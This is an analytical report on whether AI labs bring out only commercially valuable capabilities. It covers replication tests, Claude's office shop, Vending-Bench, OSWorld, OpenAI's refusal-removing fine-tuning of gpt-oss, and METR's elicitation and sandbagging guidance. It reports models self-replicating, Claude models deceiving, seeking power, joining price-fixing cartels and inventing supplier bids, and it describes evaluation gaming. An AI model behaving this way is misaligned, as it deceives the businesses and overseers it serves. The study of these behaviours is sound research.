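One forecast is that small models will match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and that small self-copying models might follow soon after. This doesn't depend on anyone training a model to replicate. If the forecast is right, a lab that wants only a cheaper, better small model could still produce one that can copy itself.

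### Replication's place in the safety frameworks

Labs once had a non-commercial reason to test for autonomous replication. It featured prominently in their safety frameworks, which link dangerous abilities to required safeguards. Google DeepMind studied much the same danger under the name self-proliferation. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy treated autonomous replication as a trigger for ASL-3, a stricter level of safeguards.

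Anthropic and OpenAI have both since reduced the importance of autonomous replication in their safety policies. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, made replication a "checkpoint" that didn't by itself require the stricter safeguards. Version 3.0, from 2026, removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds. In 2025, OpenAI moved replication from the tracked categories of its Preparedness Framework to the research categories, so its findings on replication no longer determine whether it can release a model.

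Air and colleagues record these changes but don't give the labs' reasons. The labs may have decided that replication is dangerous only in combination with other abilities, which they can test separately. They may also have wanted fewer obstacles to a release. The changes came while scores on AISI's replication tests were rising.

Replication has no customers and now has a weaker role in the safety rules, so it is a likely area for labs to overlook an ability. But they haven't ignored it completely. Anthropic's October study came after it had dropped the threshold, and the news coverage suggests that a worrying result can also bring a lab publicity.

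### The missing comparison

None of these studies measures how much a single model improves at replication after release. AISI's trend and Palisade's results for Claude and GPT both compare different models over time. The size of the post-release gain is therefore unknown, and the rising scores are not evidence that it is large.

The UK AI Security Institute found that, in late 2024, the best outside scaffolds raised the average success rate on SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, by almost 40% over the best model in a basic scaffold. It doesn't report an equivalent figure for RepliBench, though it acknowledges that its tests may generally underestimate the most that models can do.

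An older result cited by Air and colleagues is a rough hint that the set-up affects how often models replicate. In 2025, Qwen2.5-32B replicated in 70% of attempts with a simple scaffold and direct access to the target machine. In Palisade's test, the newer Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 59% of the runs in which its copying agent started (16 of 27). The older model may have done better because of its scaffold, but its task may also have been easier.

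Palisade's experiment would be a good starting point for a proper comparison. Air and colleagues used general-purpose scaffolds, didn't tune the scaffolds or prompts for particular open models, and didn't fine-tune any model for replication. They thought that either tuning or fine-tuning could plausibly raise the success rate. Researchers could spend a fixed budget on improving an open model's replication, as Wei and colleagues did for hacking with $36 of computing, and spend the same amount on improving its performance on a coding task. A much larger gain in replication than in coding would support the claim about commercial incentives.

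The people with the strongest motive to improve on the labs' results may never publish theirs. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reported that outside experts were more worried about cybercriminals using AI agents than about models acting on their own. Criminals would have good reason to work hard on eliciting replication and to hide any success, so the lack of published gains isn't good evidence that the gains are small.

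## Shops, desktops and specialist professional software

Running a shop and operating a desktop computer have obvious customers, unlike replication, but both looked neglected in 2025. The LessWrong commenter who compared them with coding guessed that Anthropic had put far less effort into either than into coding. By February 2026, Anthropic had given each a section in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which also covered tests of financial work. If the commercial claim is right, easy gains should have started to disappear from these two tasks but remained in professional software with fewer buyers.

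### Claude as a shopkeeper

In spring 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace messaging service. It could search the web and keep notes, and Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop.

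The shop Claude ran lost money. Anthropic reported that Claude passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up, and it sold metal cubes for less than they had cost. It also gave discounts to people who pressed for them. When an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers qualified for the staff discount, Claude announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

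Anthropic blamed missing scaffolding for many of these mistakes, but it also suspected that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to requests. Training in a trait that most customers want may therefore have made Claude a worse shopkeeper. That would be a different problem from the one in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, where a worker gives less effort to the task that earns no reward.

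The shop did much better in a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Claude was also running machines in New York and London. One of the most effective changes was requiring Claude to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before making an offer. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. Claude could also see what each item had cost, look up past orders in a customer database, and collect payment before buying anything.

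Anthropic still hadn't trained a model specifically to run a shop. But it had replaced Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 while adding the tools, so the results don't show how much the tools contributed. Anthropic's employees, who were the customers, had also begun to tire of pushing for bargains. A fair comparison would test Sonnet 3.7 in the new set-up and Sonnet 4.5 in the old one, with customers equally determined to get a deal.

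Some of the new scaffolding achieved little. Anthropic added a second agent, acting as chief executive, to impose discipline on the shopkeeper agent. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses. A separate agent for custom merchandise worked better, partly because the roles were clearly divided, according to Anthropic.

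Other failures persisted after the models and tools improved. The agents were willing to agree a fixed price for onions to be delivered months later, a kind of contract American law has banned since 1958. Claude tried to hire an employee as a security guard for less than California's minimum wage, and it believed a false claim about the result of a staff vote. Anthropic let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the set-ups from both phases, and the reporters found ways to get free goods. A rule that a person must review every contract and job offer would have prevented the onion and wage mistakes, but somebody would have had to foresee them. A general wariness of customers probably has to come from training.

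Within a year, the project had led to AI-run stores and cafes, as Lichtenberg reported in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026).

### Vending-Bench in the launch announcements

Andon Labs had also published a simulated version of the business, Vending-Bench, before the office shop opened. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version. An agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year and has to cope with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and demands for refunds. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs.

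Labs soon used Vending-Bench to sell their models. R&D World reported that xAI showed the test at the launch of Grok 4, which had finished with twice the net worth of its rivals. Four months later, Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* cited the model's first place on Vending-Bench 2 as evidence that it could plan over long periods. Willison gives the score from Google's launch table, and MarketNews reproduces Anthropic's claim for Opus 4.6.

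| Date | Model | Reported result | Announced by |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | Twice its rivals' net worth | xAI |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 | Google |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $3,051 more than Opus 4.5 | Anthropic |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | A step back in performance | Andon Labs |
| August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Andon Labs |

Anthropic also advertised Vending-Bench Arena, a version in which several models compete. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.6* describes how that model spent heavily on capacity for ten simulated months, then focused on profit and finished well ahead. OpenAI, by contrast, left business simulations out of its launch table for GPT-6 Astra.

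The table compares different models, so it doesn't measure how much any one model improved after release. It shows fast improvement after labs had started using the test to advertise their models, but the models were improving at most other things too. Anthropic's statement that it hadn't trained a model to be a shopkeeper suggests that better general planning and tool use account for at least part of the rise.

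Vending-Bench also shows that a task can be easy to grade but take a lot of compute to train on. The simulator calculates the final balance automatically, but a run takes many millions of tokens and produces only one main score. In the time a model takes to finish a simulated year, it could attempt many programming exercises and get a result for each.

A model may earn less because it behaves better, even if it is no worse at business, and this appears to explain the fall in May. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that earlier Claude models had deceived others and sought power to make more money. Opus 4.8 still joined price-fixing cartels, though less often, and Andon Labs found none of the other misconduct. Opus 5 then set its record partly by inventing bids from suppliers, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Companies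 are unlikely to want an agent that lies to their suppliers, so the highest-scoring model may not be the easiest to sell.

Andon Labs estimates that a strong strategy could make about $63,000 in the simulated year. It calculated this from what such a strategy would earn per day, not from people playing the game. If the August run used the same rules, Opus 5 made about 18% of that amount.

### From OSWorld to OSWorld 2.0

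Computer use means operating ordinary programs by looking at the screen, moving the mouse and typing. Anthropic first released a general-purpose model for this in October 2024 and called it experimental, cumbersome and error-prone. The main test, OSWorld, has hundreds of tasks in real programs such as Chrome and the LibreOffice office suite, and gives the agent no special connection to them.

Sixteen months later, computer use was a main selling point of Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic wrote that early users saw human-level ability on tasks such as navigating a complicated spreadsheet, though the model still lagged behind the most skilled people. An insurance customer reported a score of 94% on its own test, which included taking in new claims. OpenAI was also improving quickly, and GPT-5.3-Codex had already made a large gain on OSWorld-Verified.

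OSWorld 2.0 made computer use look much further from solved. In June 2026, the best system fully completed only 20.6% of the benchmark's tasks. OpenAI later reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, but that score includes partial credit for unfinished tasks, so it isn't directly comparable with the June figure.

Partial-credit scoring and full-completion scoring can give very different results for the same agent. Suppose each task has five steps, and an agent has a 72.6% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. With equal credit for each step, its average score is 72.6%, but it completes all five steps in only about 20% of tasks (0.726⁵). So a single agent could get close to both of the published scores. Real tasks don't have five equal and independent steps, and Astra may well complete far more than 20% of them, but we can't work out its completion rate from the partial-credit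 score.

Whether partly correct work is useful to a customer depends on the job. An expense form with four of five boxes filled in correctly may save a clerk some time, but a payment sent to the wrong account does harm even if the earlier steps were right.

### Programs with few users and few tests

OSWorld mostly covers software that millions of people use. Wang and colleagues, who found that benchmarks lean heavily towards programming, matched its tasks to only 7 of 23 broad job families. They matched GDPval, OpenAI's test of office work, to 11 families, and the Remote Labor Index, a test based on freelance projects, to 5, although they had only nine of the index's tasks to examine.

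Specialist software combines several obstacles. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to add a bracket to a machine part. In a typical design program, the agent has to rotate the part, select the right edge and enter the dimensions. The picture can look correct even if a hole is two millimetres out of place. The program may save the design in a format that only the software's maker fully understands, which makes it harder for other software to check it. Companies rarely publish their finished designs, so the model will have seen few examples in pre-training. An engineer may also need an hour to decide whether the bracket is strong enough and practical to make.

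These obstacles vary a great deal between fields, as the following rough comparison shows.

| Field | Way to avoid the screen | What software can check | What takes an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-aided design | Scripts, in many programs | Dimensions, colliding parts | Whether the part is practical to make |
| Chip design | Circuits written as code | Behaviour in simulation, timing | Whether the simulation covers the important cases |
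| Geographic mapping | Python scripts | Coordinates, areas, overlaps | Whether the data suit the question |
| Law | Ordinary text files | Whether cited cases exist | Whether an argument or clause is sound |
| Accounting | Spreadsheets, data imports | Whether debits equal credits | Whether each item is in the right category |

When a program accepts scripts, an agent can do much of the work by writing code, so programming skills should carry over. Chip design would be a particularly good test of the commercial claim because its customers are rich and a simulator can check much of the work. If outsiders still found large gains there, expensive software licences and a shortage of examples would be more likely causes than weak demand or difficult grading.

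An outsider can remove some of these obstacles by building a tool for the purpose. A connector might let the agent get the exact position of a hole from a design program instead of judging it from a picture. Anthropic noted that organisations used to need a separate connector for each old or specialised program. Finance already has many connectors. Claude's add-in for Microsoft Excel, for example, can draw on data from S&P Global, Moody's, FactSet and others, all of which have paying customers who want this.

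### What written procedures add

An outsider who knows the field but can't build software can write instructions instead. Agent Skills, an open format from late 2025, packages such instructions in a folder, sometimes with scripts. The agent sees a short description of each skill and opens the full text when needed. Developers of more than thirty agent platforms have adopted the format, and users have shared tens of thousands of skills.

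SkillsBench, the first large benchmark of these guides, compares the same agents with and without them. It has 84 tasks in 11 fields, which seven combinations of model and agent attempted in a total of 7,308 runs. Chacko and colleagues, who contrasted it with their own finding of no clear benefit in hacking, give the main results:

| Guidance | Change in success rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
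| Curated skills, all fields | +16.2 |
| Curated skills, healthcare | +51.9 |
| Curated skills, manufacturing | +41.9 |
| Curated skills, software engineering | +4.5 |
| Skills written by the model itself | −1.3 |

The healthcare score rose by 51.9 points, so it must have started at 48.1% or less, and the guidance must have removed at least 51.9% of the failures. In software engineering, where the gain was 4.5 points, the guidance could have removed the same share of failures only if agents already passed more than 91% of the tasks without it. Unless they did, a lack of room for improvement can't explain the difference between the two fields.

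However, the 84 tasks are spread across 11 fields, an average of fewer than eight per field, so two or three unusual tasks could change a field's result a lot. I trust the contrast between healthcare and software more than either field's result.

Guidance also lowered the success rate on 16 of the 84 tasks. If the average weights every task equally, the overall gain of 16.2 points means the other 68 tasks gained at least 20 points on average. One hacking exercise suggests how guidance can do harm. The agent succeeded in two of three attempts with a focused set of templates, but in only one of three with a longer guide that also contained lessons from earlier work. Those lessons apparently led it towards an unsuitable technique, though three attempts are too few to prove this.

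The pattern in SkillsBench fits both the commercial claim and the explanation Chacko and colleagues prefer, which is based on tool feedback. They propose an experiment that could help separate the two by replacing the tools' precise, structured reports with raw text while keeping the field the same. If the guides then helped more, feedback would have to be the cause, since the number of customers would not have changed.

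### Office work and a legal test in 2026

Labs now compete directly for general office work. GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval run by Artificial Analysis, compares models' work in fields such as finance and law and gives each model an Elo rating. Anthropic put Opus 4.6 about 144 points above OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 190 above its own Opus 4.5, which means it would win about 70% and 75% of comparisons with them. Alongside the model, Anthropic launched a PowerPoint product and a better Excel product, which it marketed for the same kind of work that GDPval-AA measures.

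An Elo rating only ranks models against one another and doesn't show whether an employer would accept the work. xAI's table for Grok 4.6 shows that a high rating doesn't guarantee good results in a specialist profession either. The table, reproduced in Leanware's *Grok 4.6*, includes Harvey LAB, a test of legal work.

| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
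| GDPval-AA v2 (rating) | 1526 | 1753 | 1728 | 1741 |
| APEX-Agents | 47.1% | 57.5% | 56.7% | 59.2% |
| Harvey LAB | 12.9% | 15.8% | 2.5% | 11.3% |

Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol score about the same on the two general tests of professional work. Grok 4.6's 25-point lead in rating means it should win about 54% of comparisons. On the legal test, Grok 4.6 scored more than six times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol. From Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6, the general rating rose by 227 points, but the legal score by only 2.9 percentage points.

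GPT-5.6 Sol may have scored lower because it knows less about legal work or because it had trouble with the test's scaffold. If the test gives no credit for a nearly complete answer, small differences in skill could also produce large differences in score, as they do when desktop tests count only fully completed tasks. xAI also chose which tests to show, and it had good reason to include one that it led. Running GPT-5.6 Sol in a scaffold built by legal specialists would show how much of the shortfall outsiders could remove.

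By August 2026, at least one lab was advertising a separate legal score, even though the best model in the table succeeded less than a sixth of the time. Difficult grading is a more plausible explanation for such low scores than a small market, because law has wealthy customers and two competent lawyers can disagree about whether a clause protects a client.

### Who supplies the missing expertise

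Healthcare looks different. Written guides raised success rates so much on SkillsBench that the models must have been able to do many of those tasks once they had the right procedure. It must also have been possible to automate the grading, since hardly anyone would check 7,308 runs by hand. But the models did slightly worse with guides they had written themselves than with none, so much of the gain came from people who knew the work.

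A lab could hire such people for any field, including hospital billing or land surveying, but it will recover less of the cost where there are fewer customers. In these fields, market size probably helps determine what a model can do at launch. The evidence is weaker for work that nobody has managed to turn into a pass-or-fail task, because SkillsBench couldn't include it.

Labs have found that they can serve small markets more cheaply by letting customers supply the expertise. Anthropic, for example, included skills and connectors even in its free service. A surveying firm can write its own procedures and share them with others, and Anthropic benefits without having to learn surveying. Outsiders will keep finding large gains under this arrangement, but the lab has planned for this.

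Better computer use could also reduce the need for connectors. If a model can operate any program through its screen, a lab doesn't have to decide that mapping or accounting software is worth a special project. If specialist work improves as OSWorld 2.0 scores rise, the interface was probably the main obstacle. If specialist work lags, the models more likely lack knowledge of the profession, and written procedures should continue to help.

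## Elicitation done for safety

A lab can let customers who know hospital billing find out how well its model does that work, but it has reasons to test for hacking and biological weapons abilities itself. Under their own safety policies, and increasingly at the request of governments, labs are supposed to find out before launch how dangerous a model could become. If they do this thoroughly, their scores for dangerous abilities should be close to the highest anyone can get from the model, whether or not those abilities sell. In that case, the claim that commercial incentives decide which capabilities labs bring out would be wrong about the dangerous ones, which matter most.

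### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two models whose weights anyone can download. A developer can't withdraw such a model or monitor its use, and users can retrain it. Developers of earlier open models had often reported how reliably their models refused dangerous requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that those results describe only the released version, because an attacker can train the model to stop refusing.

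OpenAI therefore trained the larger model further itself, as an attacker might. It assumed the attacker was a skilled group with good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. Such a group couldn't build the model from scratch but could train it further. OpenAI first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model kept its general ability. OpenAI then used the software it trains its own reasoning models with to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It kept the results private.

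The biology training combined web browsing with specialist material, some of which took expertise to assemble. Scores rose substantially on many tests. One test asks for long written answers about biological threats. The released model scored about zero on it because it always refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the expert baseline of roughly 20%. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though OpenAI had created training data to address that weakness. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one of four tests and lower on the other three. On four more tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, it was about level with o3 on average and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's open model R1 with browsing.

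OpenAI used 264 capture-the-flag (CTF) hacking challenges and gave the model a command line, security tools and web access. It blocked sites with published solutions and held back the professional-level challenges for the final test, where the model's score rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. OpenAI also tried training on another model's successful attempts and choosing the best of several proposed actions at each step, but no such method added more than four points.

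OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached the company's "High" danger level in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release.

### Why training on hacking added so little

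Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and teaching the model to browse. Neither helped much with hacking, because the released model had never refused the exercises and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Most of the model's failures had little to do with security. It mismanaged its time, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. OpenAI had already trained it extensively as a general agent, so Wallace and colleagues weren't surprised that extra security exercises made little difference.

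If they are right, OpenAI had not left much hacking ability undeveloped for lack of customers. The model's main weakness also limits coding agents, so OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to fix it.

The result doesn't necessarily conflict with the large gain that Wei and colleagues got from an open model for $36, because they started with an older model and compared one attempt with several. OpenAI allowed 12 attempts both before and after training, and its final test was much harder. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75% on the professional set. That many attempts might be practical for searching open-source code in private, but would probably deter an attacker on a live network.

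OpenAI may also have missed better methods. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that its training set was small and contained no newly discovered flaws in real software, and that it used simple scaffolds. A more elaborate scaffold such as ARTEMIS can help a great deal on a large network.

METR (2025) reviewed the study for OpenAI and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI had limited the review to better elicitation and additional tests that were relevant to catastrophic risk and that it could carry out within 14 business days. Such a deadline is normal before a launch, but an attacker who has the weights can keep working on them for years. In an appendix to the model card, OpenAI lists which recommendations it implemented and which it did not.

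Using o3 as the point of comparison is another weakness. OpenAI's tests had placed o3 below the High level, but Wei and colleagues found that those tests left out some ways of improving a hacking agent that take little compute. A model that scores below o3 may therefore be closer to the High level than OpenAI thought.

The comparison with other open models has the opposite bias. OpenAI didn't retrain the rival models, so the comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had. Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying on such comparisons alone, because a series of releases that each add a little could eventually reach a dangerous level.

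The study is still some evidence against the claim that commercial incentives decide which capabilities labs bring out before launch. OpenAI used its best training methods on two abilities it didn't intend to put into the product. Anyone can now test how thorough OpenAI was by using the public weights to try to beat its retrained version.

### What a thorough test involves

METR proposed a standard for this kind of work in 2024. Under its guidelines, the score should reflect what a model could do with a plausible amount of further improvement, but evaluators don't have to make every improvement first. They use one set of tasks for practice and another for the final score. They give the model at least basic training in following instructions and using tools, along with the best scaffold available. If there are several versions of the model or scaffold, the highest-scoring one counts.

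The evaluator then reads the failed runs to work out what went wrong. METR calls a failure spurious if it is easy to fix and is weak evidence about the model's ability. Examples are a refusal, a software bug, or an agent that submits an answer without checking it, with plenty of budget left. The evaluator has to fix the problem and rerun the task, patch it and continue the run, or count the run as a success. A failure is real if it has no obvious remedy, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. The evaluator should try to reduce real failures on the practice tasks but leave any that occur in the final test. METR gives the evaluator more discretion over fixes that help on one task but cause trouble on another.

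Suppose an agent succeeds in 40 of 100 runs, fails 30 for spurious reasons and 30 for real ones. An evaluator who ignores the causes will report 40%. If the evaluator fixes the spurious problems and those 30 runs then go as well as the other 70, the score will be about 57%. Counting all 30 as successes gives 70%. METR's guidelines allow both treatments, so two honest evaluators could report results 13 points apart, both well above the raw score.

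METR's list of causes of spurious failure includes one close to the commercial claim, a mismatch between the behaviour that suits a lab's main product and the behaviour that does best in the test. For example, an assistant that stops to ask for approval may please customers but fail a task it has to finish alone. GPT-5 may have stopped early in OpenAI's network tests for this reason. If so, METR's procedure would have required OpenAI to correct for it.

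At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically and that any safety margin they used is large enough to cover later progress. METR suggests checking this by asking another team to beat the score. It had not yet run a full evaluation this way, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, describes a similar approach in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Its researchers establish a baseline, run a pilot study and guard against leaked answers. They then fix glaring failures and work through prompting techniques that might help. They report unsuccessful experiments so that colleagues don't repeat them. The institute cites research in which better elicitation improved a model as much as five to twenty times more training compute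 would have.

The institute also matches its methods to different attackers. A criminal with little technical skill may only write prompts, while a well-funded group can build a system of many agents and pay to run it. A single maximum score would exaggerate the first danger or hide the second. The institute hopes such experiments can also help forecast what future models will do. It has no model to sell, so its choice of what to test doesn't depend on what customers want.

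### Elicitation duties in Europe and the United States

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets elicitation standards for the companies that sign it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Appendix 3.2 of the Code's safety chapter requires elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. The methods must also match what potential misusers could do and how the developer expects people to use the model. Examples include varying run-time compute, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and prompts.

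A state-of-the-art standard becomes stricter as methods improve. If an outsider publishes a much better scaffold, a signatory will find it harder to justify testing its next model without something comparable. But people can disagree about which methods count as state of the art. Appendix 3.5 also requires independent external evaluators, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A signatory is exempt if it shows that its model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or if it can't appoint a qualified evaluator.

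The American arrangements are voluntary and narrower. President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether a model qualifies and may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

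The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the framework. But it didn't disclose the document, the testing metrics or a start date, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. The June order doesn't say how hard the testers should try to bring out a model's abilities. The framework may contain such a standard, but the public can't check.

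The order doesn't mention biology, persuasion or autonomous replication. Separate agreements partly fill that gap. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, then called CAISI, had arranged to test developers' models before release for biological and chemical risks as well as hacking, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm. At the time of the gpt-oss study, OpenAI's framework tracked biology and chemistry, hacking and AI self-improvement. OpenAI didn't train gpt-oss for self-improvement, because it thought the model was far from the danger level and that a little more training wouldn't change that. The UK institute works on hacking, autonomous systems and criminal misuse, among other risks.

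These lists are based on ideas about danger rather than sales, and they can correct commercial neglect only for the abilities they include. No government is likely to ask a lab to bring out a model's full ability in land surveying, for example.

### Gains that a developer can't find before launch

Even a lab that followed all these rules might miss some capabilities. Goemans and colleagues argue that testing before launch may be "structurally inefficient", however hard the developer tries, because of the gains that come from run-time computing, outside systems and restricted assets.

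Run-time computing can bring a weaker model up to the level of a stronger one. Goemans and colleagues cite a method that made a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters perform about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini. A developer can test a model with more computing before launch, but it can't test every amount or every way of using it. Systems built around a model are even harder to anticipate, because outsiders keep inventing them. Once somebody publishes a good scaffold, others can copy it for free. Goemans and colleagues point to a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex attack system around Claude Code in autumn 2025.

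Developers can't access restricted assets. A government might combine a model with classified data about software flaws or weapons, and the developer couldn't reproduce the result even with an unlimited budget.

Outsiders can find a better scaffold than a lab did just by trying more designs. Suppose the quality of scaffold designs follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. If a lab tries 20 designs, its best should be about 9 points above average. If outsiders then try 2,000, their best should be about 17 points above average. The outsiders gain 8 points without being more skilled, and the lab hasn't neglected anything. The true advantage may be smaller because people copy one another, so real designs aren't independent draws.

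If labs miss capabilities because they can't try everything, outsiders should find the most in coding, which attracts more of them than almost any other field. The commercial explanation predicts the smallest gains there. Both causes can also operate together. For example, a lab might try 200 scaffolds for coding and two for accounting.

The strongest objection is that the base model still limits what any scaffold can do. Many of the impressive outside systems use models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues accept this but reply that more people can reach a dangerous level as cheap models improve, even if the frontier sets the maximum. They don't measure how much of the total gain comes from each source, but call for research that would. Most of them work for Google DeepMind, which would benefit if governments gave some responsibility for safety to cloud providers and companies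 that build on its models. That doesn't make their argument wrong, and they also admit that a developer's tests miss things, which doesn't flatter the company.

One proposal is to estimate what an actor with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, rather than search for the model's maximum capability. Developers would watch public leaderboards and code repositories for new methods and repeat the tests after launch as those methods appeared. Gains from extra computing power follow trends that researchers can extrapolate, but gains from new scaffolds are harder to forecast.

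### The incentive to score low

A lab profits from a high coding score, but a high score on a test of dangerous capabilities can lead to stricter safeguards, a delay or a cancelled launch, so the lab may prefer not to try too hard to elicit those capabilities. If so, safety rules would not offset the neglect of capabilities with little commercial value at all, and might make some scores less reliable than if they had no consequences.

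This could happen without anyone cheating. A team that gets a surprisingly low coding score will look for a bug because the company is about to advertise the result, but it has less reason to question a surprisingly low biology score, which is good news. METR also worried about deliberate "evaluation gaming", in which a developer adjusts a model to fail the particular test tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability. In its guidelines, METR therefore asks for an explanation of every failed run and treats a score that falls significantly after reruns as a warning sign. It also suggests testing the whole procedure on a "password-locked" model, which shows a certain ability only when the prompt contains a password. If the evaluators can't bring out the locked ability without the password, their method is too weak.

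Some evidence suggests that delay matters. An earlier version of the American order would have set a 90-day review instead of a 30-day one. *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (Federal News Network, 2026) reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, called the change a "game changer" because labs could now take part without postponing releases. "In the AI race, every day counts," he wrote. His remarks show pressure on launch dates, but not that any lab has weakened a test because of it. Labs have also openly given some tests less weight, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with replication, which removes the consequence of a score without changing the score itself.

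The gpt-oss study is a good place to look for this incentive because a High score would have been a much bigger obstacle to releasing gpt-oss than to releasing a closed model. OpenAI could add safeguards to a closed model that scored High, as it had just done with ChatGPT Agent, which it treated as High in biology. It had no comparable safeguards for weights that anyone could download and retrain. OpenAI still removed the refusals, used its best training methods and asked METR for criticism. It also set the limits of that criticism and made the final judgement itself, so the study is evidence against the worry but doesn't rule it out.

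Hacking is a special case because a high score can now help sales, as the attention paid to Claude Mythos Preview suggests. A high score in biology helps sales less, so the incentive to score low is probably stronger there.

Outside testers could reduce the problem, but their position in the United States is weak. The Commerce Department's centre, since renamed CAISSI, had no permanent leader in November 2026 and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Its budget of $10 million a year was about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Companies that signed a White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The milestones in that report cover internal controls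 and keeping models out of systems they shouldn't enter, but don't include a standard for elicitation.

Comparing a lab's scores on tests of dangerous capabilities with those of an outside team that has the same unrestricted model would directly test whether the lab makes too little effort to bring those capabilities out. If outsiders regularly got higher scores from the model in hacking and biology but not in coding, weak effort by the lab would be a likely cause. When testing GPT-5, the outside tester Irregular found more progress in hacking than OpenAI did, but OpenAI published both results, which it had no reason to do if it wanted to keep the score low.
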